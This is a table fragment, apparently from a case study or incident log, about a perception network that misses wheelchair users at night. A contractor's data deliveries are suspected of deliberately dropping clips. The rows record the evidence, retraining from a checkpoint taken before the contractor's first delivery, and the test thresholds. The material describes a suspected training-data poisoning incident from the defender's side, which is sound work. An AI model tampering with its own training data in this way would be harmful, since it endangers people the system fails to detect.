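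| 14 | The contractor blames software that deletes a clip when it can't blur a face. On 20 trusted clips of wheelchair users at night, the software deletes three. | Record an attack as probable but unproven, since the software explains only a small part of the loss. Pass the file to the lawyers and continue with the repair. |
| 38 | Trusted cars have recorded 10,700 clips on city night shifts, including 160 of wheelchair users. With the contractor's clips set aside, the category makes up 0.21% of the data. | Add no extra weight. Retrain from the last checkpoint before the contractor's first delivery. |
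| 52 | The new network detects the wheelchair user in all 60 separate encounters on streets outside the training data. Its failure rate could still be as high as 5%. | Keep the restriction until the test reaches 300 encounters. Check the contractor's night shifts for other missing categories. |
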